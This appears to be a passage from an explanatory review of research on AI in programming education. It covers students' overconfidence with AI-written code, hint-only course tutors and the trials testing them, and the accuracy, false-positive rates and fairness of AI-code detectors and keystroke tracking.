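In a survey afterwards, students said AI had helped them understand the code and made them more confident. Instructors saw many of them struggle with the addition, which the researchers had designed to be easy. The students rated it only moderately difficult and reported relying on AI less than the instructors had observed.

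This is close to the situation of a student who pastes in a maze program and then has to change it, but the evidence is thin. It consists of survey answers and instructors' impressions, with no published marks for either part, and no comparison group wrote the first program without AI. Beginners often find it hard to extend a program a week later, even one they wrote themselves, so AI may not cause all the difficulty.

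An earlier study, *The Widening Gap* (Prather, Reeves and colleagues, 2024), popularized the phrase "illusion of competence" in this field. The researchers watched 21 beginners at a small American university write a C++ program with Copilot and ChatGPT, and tracked their eye movements. The program had to read a series of numbers and report whether more of them were positive or negative. Twenty students finished within the 35-minute limit.

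Eleven students had no serious trouble. They knew what they wanted to write, accepted suggestions that matched it and ignored the rest. The other ten misread the problem, skipped the planning or followed misleading suggestions, and most of them still produced a working program. One student got stuck, pasted the problem into ChatGPT and copied the counting method from its solution. The student later said that ChatGPT "helped me validate my initial problem solving". Another deleted everything and pasted in ChatGPT's program, then described Copilot as completing "stuff you would already type".

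Prather and colleagues concluded that struggling students often thought they had done better than they had. They compared what students said with what the recordings showed, but did not test the students afterwards. The tools in the study are also out of date. Copilot's constant suggestions caused several of the students' problems, and a student with a current agent would get a correct program without running into them. She would have even less reason to suspect that she had missed something.

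### Developers who judged themselves fairly well

A recent experiment suggests the opposite. For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) recruited 35 students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. Each participant wrote one short program alone, wrote another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted mistakes in the participant's two programs and in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

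| | Written alone | Written with the assistant | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mistakes found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Time per mistake found, after statistical adjustment | 32.5 seconds | 41.6 seconds | 87.2 seconds |
| Share of the mistakes found that people put down to remembering the code | 59.3% | 34.3% | Not applicable |

People knew the code they had written with AI less well than code they had written alone, but much better than code they had never seen. The recall results from Sydney also showed that students remember less of a program when ChatGPT helped write it. Before searching for mistakes, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood their two programs, from 1 to 5. These ratings were somewhat informative, as each extra point was associated with about 20% less time per mistake found.

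This is the best evidence that people can judge their own understanding of AI-assisted code, but their ratings matched their performance only loosely. Eighteen of the 33 gave both programs the same rating, although on average people did better on the one they had written alone. Twelve rated their own program higher and three rated the AI-assisted one higher. The link between ratings and speed was barely statistically significant.

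Ratings can also rise with performance and still be too high. If every student overestimates her score by 20 points, the students who expect the highest scores will still score highest. Oertel and colleagues showed that higher ratings went with better performance, but not whether the ratings were accurate. Rozenblit and Keil's participants, by contrast, lowered their ratings after trying to explain something.

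### Does experience explain the difference?

Experienced programmers may notice gaps in their understanding that beginners miss, which would explain why the studies' results differ. The beginners in *The Widening Gap* and the German students who were new to Python overrated themselves. The graduate students with Copilot, the computing students with an agent and the professionals who learned Trio mostly realised that they had learned less. Someone who has spent years fixing programs knows what it feels like to understand one, while a beginner may have little to judge by except a full score from the autograder.

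Experience is probably not the whole explanation. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were as confident when they misjudged an incorrect assertion as when they recognised a correct one. In Oertel and colleagues' sample, people with more years of professional work were slightly slower at finding mistakes, while those who rated their general programming skill higher were faster. The study did not test whether more experienced people rated themselves more accurately.

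The studies also asked people different things. Most people can tell that they thought less with AI than they would have alone, because they remember how little effort it took. It is much harder for them to tell whether a particular assertion is true, or whether they would see why finding the cheapest route needs a different algorithm. A beginner might admit she learned less with ChatGPT and still be sure she could explain her maze program.

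Beginners who score badly can also seem more overconfident than they are. A low score on a short test is partly bad luck, so a student who rated herself accurately will seem to have overrated herself if she did worse than usual that day. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this explains some of the well-known finding that unskilled people overestimate their skills, although researchers disagree about how much. A study that gave beginners and experienced programmers the same AI-written code, rating scale and test could tell us more about beginners' overconfidence than existing studies can.

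### How a student can check for herself

A student at any level of experience can get better evidence of whether she understands code than her own impression. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* describes trying to explain something as a way to expose an illusion of understanding, and found that explaining even something unrelated can do this. She should close the conversation with the model first, because she may only repeat its explanation if she can still see it. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) suggests other evidence, including tracing the code, finding a fault in it and making a requested change some time later.

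A student can check her understanding of a program more easily than her understanding of a zipper, because she can predict what the program will do and then run it. For the maze, she could write down how many squares the program will have marked when it returns, then print the number and see whether it is nine. She could also predict what happens if she deletes the check for visited squares. The model's explanation may lead her to expect the program to loop forever. On the small maze, though, the check only saves work. Without it, the program returns the same seven squares, because the shortest route still reaches the front of the queue before any longer one.

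If her predictions are right, she could add the tunnel and make the program choose the cheaper route, without asking a model. A day or two later she could try to write the search again from an empty file. Rewriting it immediately is a weaker test because she may still remember the lines.

None of the studies above tested whether such checks help students learn, and the checks don't repair the gaps they expose. Most of the Northeastern students said they had traced the code, but they still got most of the tasks wrong, often because they didn't know what a piece of Python meant. A student who gets stuck on `word[::-1]` has at least found something specific to ask about, and a one-line answer would let her go back to tracing the program herself.

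## Can an AI tutor help without doing the work?

A student stuck on `word[::-1]` needs one line of explanation, but a general chatbot may also give her the finished function. Some courses now offer their own assistant instead, usually a commercial model with added instructions and course material. A hint-only tutor gives hints and asks questions but withholds full solutions. Teachers hope it will help a stuck student continue while leaving her the part of the work she learns from.

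### How to build a hint-only tutor

One of the best-known examples is the AI tutor in Harvard's CS50. The staff first tried it with about 70 students in summer 2023, then opened it to thousands of online learners and about 500 students on campus. It appears on screen as a rubber duck, because programmers sometimes find mistakes by explaining their code aloud to a toy duck. The software sends each question to a commercial model along with instructions from the staff. David Malan, who teaches the course, quoted some of these instructions to The Harvard Independent. They tell the model to be a "friendly and supportive teaching assistant", to discuss only CS50 and computer science, and not to give full answers to problem sets. They work much like the tutoring requests that Xiao and colleagues taught students to write, except that students can't leave them out.

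Instructions alone are not enough, because the model may not follow them and also needs to see the assignment and the student's code. *Iris* (Bassner, Frankford and Krusche, 2024) describes how the Technical University of Munich dealt with both problems in a tutor of the same name, built into the website where students submit programs and get their test results. When a student asks a question, the model first rates its relevance from 1 to 10, and the student has to rephrase it if it scores below 5. The model then chooses which of the student's files to read and writes a reply based on those files, the assignment text, the test results and the earlier conversation. Before the student sees the reply, the model checks it against the rules and rewrites it if it gives too much away.

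Those rules forbid Iris from giving code, pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-English) or concrete implementation steps. Instead, it should offer a single clue or ask a question in return. The instructions also contain sample answers, including a polite refusal to write the whole program. Bassner and colleagues added the final check because GPT-3.5, the model they used, tended to reveal solutions even when told not to.

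A tutor can also be given a correct solution to consult but not reveal. Without one, a model that misunderstands the task may send the student in the wrong direction. In the high school trial mentioned earlier, Bastani and colleagues gave their tutor the teachers' solutions and notes on common mistakes. But a tutor can reveal anything in its instructions, so including a solution makes a final check more important.

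Designers disagree about how much code to allow. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several tools for programming students. CodeHelp withholds the solution, CodeAid withholds runnable code, and Iris also withholds the steps. The designers of a tutor for a Harvard physics course instructed it to give away one step at a time and never the full solution in one message, according to The Hechinger Report.

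AI tutors designed to help without doing the work can still give away solutions or make mistakes. *Teaching with AI*, a review of 58 studies by Elnaffar, Rashidi and Abualkishik (2026), reports that the CS50 duck answered 88% of course questions correctly, so about one answer in eight was wrong. One student told The Harvard Independent that the duck sometimes tried to give solutions without fully explaining why they worked.

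### A hint about the maze

The student in the earlier example typed `pop` instead of `popleft` and got a route of eleven squares. If she asked a hint-only tutor with rules like those of Iris to correct the function, the tutor would decline to rewrite it and might ask, "When two routes are waiting in the queue, which one does your program extend next?"

She answers that it extends the older one. The tutor can see from her file that this is wrong, but it doesn't say so. It suggests that she write down the queue where the path splits, then check which route her line removes. She writes down two routes, the straight one added first and the loop second, and finds that `pop` takes the loop. She looks up how to remove the first item instead, changes the word herself and gets seven squares.

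This might take her five minutes, and she also finds out that she was wrong about her own program. But the exchange only works if she is willing to pick up a pencil. If she replies "just tell me", the tutor has to choose between giving in and refusing again.

### Trials that compare hints with full answers

The Technical University of Munich compared Iris with ChatGPT in a randomised trial in an introductory course. Students had 90 minutes to write a program that adds up numbers using several threads that run at the same time. One group could use Iris, another unrestricted ChatGPT and a third only ordinary web resources. On Iris' *Study Results* page, the developers report figures for the 275 students in the analysis.

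| | Iris (91 students) | ChatGPT (88) | No AI (96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exercise | 57.5% | 71.8% | 29.9% |
| Frustration (higher is worse) | 3.21 | 3.13 | 4.09 |
| Motivation (higher is better) | 2.82 | 2.64 | 2.42 |

Both AI groups did far better on the exercise than the group without AI, and the students with hints scored almost twice as high as those without AI. All three groups knew more about the topic afterwards, but neither their gains nor their scores on a code-reading test differed significantly. A high mark on homework done with a hint-only tutor may therefore also overstate what a student knows, though probably by less than one earned with ChatGPT.

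The Munich researchers call ChatGPT a "comfort trap" because students found it easier and more helpful than Iris but didn't learn more from it. The university's summary, *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), goes further and associates unrestricted use with less learning. The test results don't support this, since students learned about as much with ChatGPT as with Iris, although with about 90 students in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence that only Iris improved motivation is also weak. Only Iris users were significantly more motivated than students without AI, but the difference between Iris and ChatGPT users could have been due to chance. The researchers also removed more than a third of the original 452 participants because of data quality problems.

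Bastani and colleagues found a clearer benefit from withholding answers in a semester-long study of about 1,000 high school mathematics pupils. Those who practised with unrestricted GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it. Another group used a tutor that gave hints without revealing its stored solutions. These pupils solved 127% more practice problems than pupils without AI and did about as well on the exam, so the restrictions prevented the loss but didn't increase learning.

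The results may differ from Munich's because the trials differed in length. A single 90-minute session may be too short for letting an AI do the work to cause measurable harm, while pupils who let GPT-4 solve their problems throughout a semester miss a lot of practice. This is only a guess, because the subjects, ages and tests also differed.

Delaying an AI tutor's help may also hurt students who want to learn. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students economics material to study for an exam that paid them for correct answers. Access to an AI tutor raised scores by 0.23 SD, and students who could use it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who first had to read on their own. The study restricted when students could get help, not whether the tutor gave full answers, so the result doesn't contradict Bastani's.

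### Two large trials with opposite results

The results of the two largest recent university trials came out in autumn 2026. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied an assistant that the University of Maryland had built for its own courses. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let each instructor decide what to build.

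| | Maryland | 19 universities |
|---|---|---|
| When | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Students | 2,379 | 7,200 |
| Subjects | From English and maths to biology and social sciences | Applied statistics, machine learning, optimisation, data analysis and similar |
| What the researchers randomised | 30 instructors, to have the assistant or not | 55 classes, to introduce AI at once or a term later |
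| Tool | One assistant based on GPT-4o, which answered directly unless the instructor changed the setting | Instructors' own designs, most of which asked for an attempt before giving an answer |
| Measure of learning | Final course grades | Supervised exams without AI |
| Effect | −0.37 SD between sections of the same course; −0.29 SD across all courses | +0.32 SD counting every student equally; +0.26 SD counting every class equally |

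These effects are large. A drop of 0.37 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile, and a gain of 0.32 SD would move her to about the 63rd.

The Maryland figure is hard to interpret as the effect of using a tutor, because only about 15% of the students who had the assistant ever opened it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that about 40% of those users had only one session. If the whole loss came from the users, they would have had to drop by about 2.5 SD on average, enough to take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class, and a handful of chatbot questions can't plausibly cause a drop that large.

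The assistant could have affected the other students indirectly. Students may take an AI assistant on the course page as a sign that AI is fine for everything, and then use ChatGPT more. Participation in online discussions, assignments and quizzes fell by 0.90 SD, and if some of that work counted towards the grade, students would have lost marks without necessarily knowing less. The loss could also come from differences between instructors, since there were only 15 on each side and a few strict markers in one group would affect the result. The estimate across all courses was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Maryland's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, "We don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has postponed a wider launch.

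The trial provides even less evidence about hint-only tutors, because Liu and colleagues measured the effect of adding an assistant that mainly gave answers and that few people wanted. Instructors could switch the assistant to a mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two had that mode on at the end of term. Students sought information, explanations or solutions in 73.8% of their requests and feedback on their own work in 0.7%.

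Li and colleagues' trial is stronger evidence about learning, because supervised exams measure what students can do without AI. Instructors built coaching agents that question students, tutors for exam practice, simulated business meetings and guides to the course material. The average class used the tools for three such purposes. The researchers measured how each class's exam scores changed from earlier terms, then compared the changes in classes with and without the new tools.

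There are reasons for caution here too. The uncertainty range for the student-level effect is 0.06 to 0.59 SD, so the true gain could be small. The exam results cover 4,768 of the 7,200 students, partly because the researchers dropped classes whose exams allowed AI or didn't reliably prevent it. That was sensible, but they decided it after registering their plan. Instructors also knew which classes had the AI and may have steered its practice questions towards their own exams. When asked what they valued most, 49% of the students who answered mentioned practice and exam preparation, and only 2% mentioned support for critical thinking.

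Li and colleagues believe their result differs from Maryland's because the instructors in their 19-university trial designed the tools themselves. This explanation fits the Maryland case, where instructors could have adapted their assistant but mostly didn't. But no class in the trial received a standard tool, so the trial can't separate the effect of the instructors' designs from that of a good standard tool. It was also too small to compare different kinds of tool, and unlimited practice questions may have contributed as much to the gain as withheld answers. One instructor rewrote the AI's instructions several times and reported that it still "kept giving out details".

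Neither trial covered introductory programming. A programming teacher could reasonably infer that AI built around a particular course can help students on supervised exams, and that a general assistant introduced with little preparation probably won't. Withholding answers may be part of the reason, but the best evidence for that is still Bastani's trial.

### When the tutor refuses

During the session in the Munich trial, one group used Iris and another used ChatGPT. At home, a student can ask both the same question. The obvious objection to hint-only tutors is that a student who is refused an answer will open an unrestricted chatbot, so the tutor won't have protected anyone's learning.

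CS50 prohibits AI tools that suggest or complete answers unless a course explicitly allows them, but it permits its own AI tutor, the CS50 Duck. The rule is clear, but it doesn't stop a student who is willing to break it. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students turned off a tutor's restrictions when given the option. They also describe school pupils who were given an AI that only asked questions, and who at first did the minimum and eventually refused to take part.

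Records from a large mathematics platform suggest that many students take their exercises to outside chatbots. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 27% relative to the graph problems. A similar gap appeared in unsupervised placement tests but not in supervised ones. When students faced word problems again under supervision, their odds of answering correctly had fallen by about 25%, though the drop could be as small as 2%. The study has no direct record of AI use, but it is hard to think of another cause that would affect only the problems students can paste, and only when they are unsupervised.

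ChatGPT doesn't fully explain the low use of course tutors. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy's AI tutor in daily maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. The tutor was set up to coach and was available on screen. Although 96% of pupils tried it at least once, pupils messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Many of the messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested question. Pupils gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about what earlier research found for Khan Academy without AI.

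University students vary widely in how much they use AI tutors. In the three Munich courses that Bassner and colleagues studied, 221 of 1,655 students sent the AI tutor Iris at least ten messages. About a third of the class did so in the course for management students, but only 6% did in the course for computer science students. Human tutors were also available, and some students may not have needed help. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) found that students at highly selective universities were more likely to use AI tutors in depth, so the students who most need a tutor may benefit least.

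Students who use an AI tutor may get help they would not have asked a person for. Of the 121 Iris users who answered the Munich survey, 92% felt comfortable asking it questions without fear of judgement, and 62% felt safe asking things they wouldn't dare ask a tutor or professor. Only 35% preferred it to a human tutor. This can help a beginner who is too embarrassed to say in class that she doesn't know what a queue is, even though she could have asked ChatGPT instead.

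### Giving way one decision at a time

A tutor that never gives in leaves a stuck student with a good reason to go elsewhere. Hou and colleagues built one that gives more help each time a student fails to use a hint, and goes back to the smallest hint as soon as she makes progress. It does this separately for each decision in the program. Take the student who has added the tunnel to her maze and switched to a queue that releases the cheapest route first, but still gets the tunnel because her program marks squares too early. The tutor's steps might look like this:

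| Step | What the tutor gives | Example for the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names the decision and points to where the answer is | "Look at the line that marks a square as visited. When should that happen?" |
| 2 | Asks again with a specific hint | "The tunnel marks the exit at once. What happens when a cheaper route gets there?" |
| 3 | Offers a similar, smaller problem | "A shopper takes the first price she hears, though other shops have yet to reply. When could she safely choose?" |
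| 4 | Answers this one question and goes on | "Mark the square when its route leaves the queue." |

Hou and colleagues compared this escalating tutor with an unrestricted one and with one that only asked questions. Each of 131 adults used a different tutor for each of three short Python tasks, such as a bus-fare calculator. The escalating tutor frustrated people less than the question-only tutor. It also gave the full answer less often, in about one session in 16 compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, which had to provide the answer when people said they were giving up.

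However, the restricted tutor put its own code or plans into people's work twice as often as the unrestricted tutor did. It made people settle the decisions first and then did much of the building. That could suit a course on designing software with AI, but a beginner who has to learn to write a loop wouldn't get practice writing one. The study also didn't test what people could do afterwards, so it shows that a tutor can withhold answers without frustrating people, but not that they learn more. Participants often ignored the tutor's questions, even though they were being paid to finish.

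Teachers can also assign work with an AI tutor instead of leaving students to seek it out. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a "five-percent problem" in educational software, a rule of thumb that only about one student in 20 uses a tool as its makers recommend. In an Arizona school district where teachers could assign problems in an AI maths tutor called Goblins, half of 6,000 pupils solved at least two problems a week. Those pupils also had higher test scores, but they may have been keener on maths, and only 6% of all pupils used the tool for half an hour a week. A programming teacher could similarly have students trace a short search with the tutor in a supervised lab, where they can't switch to ChatGPT instead of answering the tutor's questions.

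## Can teachers tell that AI wrote the code?

When a student gets a program from ChatGPT, the teacher usually sees only the finished file. *Editrail* (Zhang, Jhou et al., 2026) surveyed 27 lead programming instructors at 15 universities on how they spot AI-written work. Twelve relied on checking by hand for signs such as unusually polished code or syntax the course had not covered. One wrote, "We can't have any concrete evidence unless students confess". Only 27 of the 208 instructors contacted replied, so the answers may not be typical. Software can give teachers more evidence, either by analysing the finished file or by recording how the student wrote it.

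### Comparing students' code with AI solutions

Similarity checkers find little when a model writes each student a new program. Racovan, May and colleagues (2026) describe in *Argus* a second-level C programming course at Purdue University that still ran MOSS in spring 2026. MOSS found only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, fewer than in earlier years, but the staff concluded by other means that almost half the class had used AI.

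A similarity checker can help detect AI-written code if the teacher asks several models to solve the assignment and adds their answers to the class's files. *Using pseudo-AI submissions for detecting AI-generated code* (2025) proposes this method, which works only if models tend to produce similar programs. *Same Same But Different* (2025) found that programs written by GPT-4 resembled each other more than students' programs did, though newer models' programs may vary more.

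The comparison is less useful for short exercises, because an honest solution often looks much like a model's. In the Dutch course described earlier, Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues found that some submissions for the arithmetic assignment matched an AI solution exactly, while a quarter had no detectable similarity to either AI solution. The scores are therefore not very informative for programs this short. On the two longer assignments, no submission matched an AI solution exactly.

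Comparing a student's program with AI solutions is most useful when the assignment allows many designs and the two share an odd choice or a mistake. One instructor in the survey noticed that a few students' programs had the same bug as ChatGPT's solution. A student whose program doesn't match may still have used AI, because models can write many different solutions.

### How an AI-code detector works

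An AI-code detector is software that estimates from a single program whether a model wrote it. Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable the code is, assuming that models write more predictable code than people do. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these methods on code from public repositories. When set to flag 1% of the human-written files, each method caught less than 1% of the files that AI had written or changed, which is no better than flagging files at random.

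Other detectors learn from labelled examples. Xu and colleagues built one from a small code-writing model by training one version of it on AI-written files and another on human-written files. The detector goes through a program one token at a time (a token is roughly a word or symbol) and compares how likely each version considers the token that comes next:

```
score of a token = log( probability in AI version / probability in human version )
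```

Suppose the next token in a maze program is the name `visited`, and the AI version gives it a probability of 0.6 while the human version gives it 0.2. The ratio is 3 and its logarithm, the token's score, is about 1.1, which counts as evidence of AI. If the following token is an equals sign and both versions give it 0.95, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0. The detector averages the scores over the whole file and flags it if the average is above a threshold.

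The division removes the effect of code that anyone would have written, which the predictability methods can't distinguish from AI code. But a ten-line exercise still provides little evidence because it has few tokens to average. Lowering the threshold catches more copied work but also flags more honest work, so a detector's catch rate means little without its false-positive rate, the share of honest work it wrongly flags.

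### How well detectors do on student code

The best results come from detectors trained on introductory assignments like the ones they will check. Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) at the University of Tokyo reported over 99% accuracy in *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses*. On past coursework, their detector flagged almost nothing from 2022 and over 40% of submissions from 2024. The 2022 result is reassuring because few students could have used ChatGPT by then, so nearly any flag would have been a mistake. Accuracy alone is less informative, because if half of the test programs were honest, a detector that is wrong on 1% of all programs could be wrong on as many as 2% of the honest ones.

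*Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) describes a detector from the University of California, Riverside, trained on thousands of C++ submissions and an equal number of AI solutions to the same tasks. Racovan and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The score combines the share of AI programs the detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They note that the course reuses its assignments and that the AI solutions used for training came only from OpenAI and Google models.

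A detector can do much worse on code unlike the examples it was trained on. When set to wrongly flag 1% of human-written files, Xu and colleagues' detector caught an average of 48% of the AI-involved files in the researchers' own tests. On a collection of code from another source, it caught 14.5%, which rose to 94% after it was trained on examples from that collection. A teacher who writes new assignments each year, partly to stop students from reusing old answers, may therefore get worse results than the published figures suggest.

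There is much less evidence about larger student programs. Xu and colleagues tested professional code, but larger assignments are likely to present the same difficulty, since a person and a model may both have written parts of the file. One detector they used for comparison gave a fully AI-written file a higher score than a human one in about 95% of pairs. When a model had only revised or filled in parts of a person's file, this fell to between 57% and 65%, where 50% is guessing. Students' edits to AI-written code also lower accuracy, and Racovan and colleagues cite research in which even minor changes made detectors much less reliable. The MIT committee, discussing detectors in general, similarly considers some of them reasonably accurate on purely AI-generated text but unlikely to detect that a student used AI for an outline or to edit a section.

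Xu and colleagues ran their detector on 19,445 files from projects created before 2022 and found few false positives. It flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of the files, depending on the scoring method, though the rate varied between programming languages and in the worst one was about ten times the overall figure. When it was used to identify the particular lines that AI had written, it wrongly marked 17% of the lines in these files, so a teacher who showed a student the highlighted lines as proof would often be pointing at a person's work.

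### How many of the flagged students are innocent?

A teacher with a list of flagged students needs to know how many of them are honest. She can't work that out from the false-positive rate alone, because the answer also depends on how many students copied and how many of those the detector caught.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector catches 80% of copies and wrongly flags 5% of honest work. If 10% of a class of 300 copy, it flags 24 of the 30 copiers and 13 or 14 of the 270 honest students, so over a third of the flagged students are innocent. If 40% copy, it flags 96 of the 120 copiers and 9 of the 180 honest students, so about 9% of the flagged students are innocent. In general, the innocent share of flagged students is (1 − *p*)*f* / ((1 − *p*)*f* + *pd*), where *p* is the share of students who copy, *d* is the share of copies caught and *f* is the false-positive rate.

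The same sum with measured rates gives these results:

| Detector | Copies caught | Honest work flagged | Innocent share of those flagged, if 10% copy | Innocent share, if 40% copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 80% | 5% | 36% | 9% |
| Xu and colleagues, after training on the same kind of code | 94% | 1% | 9% | 2% |
| Xu and colleagues, average in their own tests | 48% | 1% | 16% | 3% |
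| Xu and colleagues, on unfamiliar code | 14.5% | 1% | 38% | 9% |

The last detector rarely flags honest work, but its flags are no more trustworthy than the illustrative detector's. If 10% of students copied, it would flag about four copiers and three honest students. It misses so many copiers that even a few false flags make up a large share of the total.

Both copying rates are realistic. The Riverside course cited 10% to 15% of about 350 students for copying from AI, and the Purdue staff concluded that 46% of their class had used it. A flag is more likely to be wrong in a class where fewer students copy.

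The risk also builds up over a term. If errors were independent, a course that checked 13 assignments at a 1% false-positive rate each would flag about 12% of honest students at least once (1 − 0.99¹³). *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports this effect with text detectors. On essays written before ChatGPT, false-positive rates were low for single essays but higher for applicants, who each submit several. For one of the two detectors, the rate per essay rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

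The errors are probably not independent, because a student whose style resembles a model's will tend to write that way every week. Fewer honest students would then be flagged than if the errors were independent, but some would be flagged repeatedly, and a teacher could easily mistake three flags for three separate pieces of evidence.

### Evidence from how a student worked

A student writing the maze program herself would normally run it many times, get a route of eleven squares, look for the mistake and change a line. A record of that work can be better evidence than the finished file. *From Idea to Classroom in Days* (2026) lists signs that researchers look for, including sudden jumps in the amount of code, few edits before a correct solution, and a program written straight from top to bottom. It notes that such records are hard to alter.

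At Purdue, students work on a university server that saves a copy of their code each time they test it. Argus, the software that Racovan and colleagues built, gives each student a score from these copies. The score rises when the code has features the course hasn't taught and the task doesn't need, when the student finishes unusually fast, and when many new lines appear within a short time. A feature counts for less if many classmates use it. The researchers also ran Argus on earlier years of the course and compared the scores with results on supervised written exams.

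| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation between score and exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 (first midterm only) |
| 2022 | 0.5 | Near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | Near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

High Argus scores were linked to poor exam results only after capable AI tools spread. This is good evidence that the score measures AI use, because if Argus simply picked out weak programmers, the link should have appeared in 2020 and 2022 too. The low early scores also suggest that Argus seldom flagged honest work then. It may flag more honest work now, because students who learn C from a model's explanations could pick up its style and use it in their own code.

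Staff treated a high score only as a reason to look further. In spring 2026, three staff members each spent about eight hours reviewing the students with the highest scores, typically for a minute and a half per student. Each judged the cases separately, then they met to agree. They flagged 267 of 584 students and cleared four of the 150 with the highest scores. Some of those four had pasted text from the assignment description, and others used advanced features consistently enough to suggest that they had programmed before. The flagged students averaged 62% on the exams, compared with 74% for the others.

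Those four are only the mistakes that the staff recognised. Nobody had an independent record of who had used AI, and the reviewers worked down a list ranked by suspicion. The exam gap shows that flagged students as a group had learned less, but an individual may do badly for many reasons.

Comparing students with their classmates can also make honest work look strange. Beal, Leung and colleagues work for the textbook company zyBooks. Their paper, *Tapping into Student Behavior Insights to detect struggle in CS programming assignments* (2025), describes a zyBooks tool that reports working time, test runs and the share of code a student pasted. In a Java course of 73 students, the tool marked one student as an outlier on an exercise for spending 37 minutes on it and running the code far more often than others. The company's staff believe that this student worked honestly while most of the class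 got solutions elsewhere.

The records also showed that 39 of the 73 students had, on at least one exercise, pasted in a solution from outside after working alone, usually for 5 to 15 minutes. Beal and colleagues infer the outside source from the pasted code, so some cases may be wrong. If most are right, a teacher could use the records to offer help to a student who is stuck on queues, instead of waiting for a case to report.

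### Recording AI use, and what it costs

Editrail records more than pastes. One add-on records each keystroke in the student's code editor and her conversations with GitHub Copilot, and another records her use of ChatGPT in the browser. The teacher sees a timeline of the program, with separate colours for code pasted from AI, code that Copilot completed automatically and code that the student typed but closely resembles a model's answer. The teacher can also see whether the student changed the code afterwards.

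Zhang and colleagues tested Editrail on recordings of 20 people, many of them students, writing two Python programs. Twelve participants, mostly teaching assistants and tutors, answered questions about who had used AI and how. They scored 79% on average with Editrail and 31% with only the finished code and the Copilot conversations, and took about the same time either way. Without Editrail, several felt they understood the AI use well even though they scored badly.

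A teacher with one suspicious file has no such record, so the test shows how well people can read complete evidence, not whether they can detect hidden AI use. Participants also disagreed about what the evidence meant. Some took large blocks of AI code as a sign that the student could put a working program together, while others thought the student had learned little. Some thought repeated changes to AI code showed careful checking, while others thought the student was struggling.

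Recording everything burdens students who have done nothing wrong. Their graders can see their false starts, and software that monitors a browser may record activity unrelated to the course. Zhang and colleagues also worry that what teachers see could reinforce their biases about students. They therefore let students switch the tracking off at any time, which protects privacy, but a gap in the record is then not proof of cheating. If a course requires tracking, honest students have to work in the approved editor and can lose marks when the software fails.

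*I never knew what Provena did* (2026) describes an introductory Python course at a large American public university in spring 2026. The course banned AI and required all 158 students to install Provena, which records keystrokes and other activity in the code editor. A tenth of each homework grade depended on whether the software had collected a log. Nobody had yet tested how accurately the logs reveal cheating, so the instructors didn't use them to look for it or to confront anyone. That was fair to the students, but it also meant they were monitored before anyone knew whether the monitoring worked.

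The committee at MIT suggests a less intrusive method, in which students work on a platform that saves earlier versions and hand in the history with the assignment. The history shows whether a student finished in a few minutes what normally takes hours, without recording her browser. Students can also use it to see how their own ideas developed. Teachers still can't tell from the history what caused a sudden jump, because a student who copies in a program she wrote in another editor leaves the same trace as one who pastes it from ChatGPT.

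### From suspicion to accusation

Even a correct flag may not show that a student broke a rule. Brown University's *AI detection and limitations* tells teachers that a detector may indicate that AI was involved but can't determine how the student used it. In a course that allows AI for debugging, whether the student broke a rule depends on how they used it. At MIT, the disciplinary committee does not accept a detector's result alone as sufficient evidence, and the AI committee wants the university to state what evidence a case needs.

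If the standard of proof is only that cheating is more likely than not, a panel could punish every flagged student in the illustrative class where 10% copy, because each has about a 64% chance of being guilty. More than a third of those punished would be innocent. A second sign helps if it is independent of the first. If a suspicious jump in the edit history turns up in 60% of copiers and 6% of honest students, only about 5% of the students with both signs would be innocent. But an experienced programmer who drafts code elsewhere may trigger both signs for the same harmless reason.

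Legal experts quoted in ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* warn that universities may discipline students without meaningful evidence, using tools that can't explain their decisions. Turnitin, which sells a widely used detector, advises against relying on it to accuse students. Asking a chatbot is no better. One writer quoted in the article gave ChatGPT a text written before ChatGPT was released, and it estimated a 60% to 80% chance that AI had written it.

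There is little systematic evidence on how often wrongful accusations end in punishment. The zyBooks outlier and the four cleared students at Purdue are documented false alarms, but neither study followed accused students through hearings or appeals. An honest student may also have no good way to prove she wrote her own program unless she kept earlier versions.

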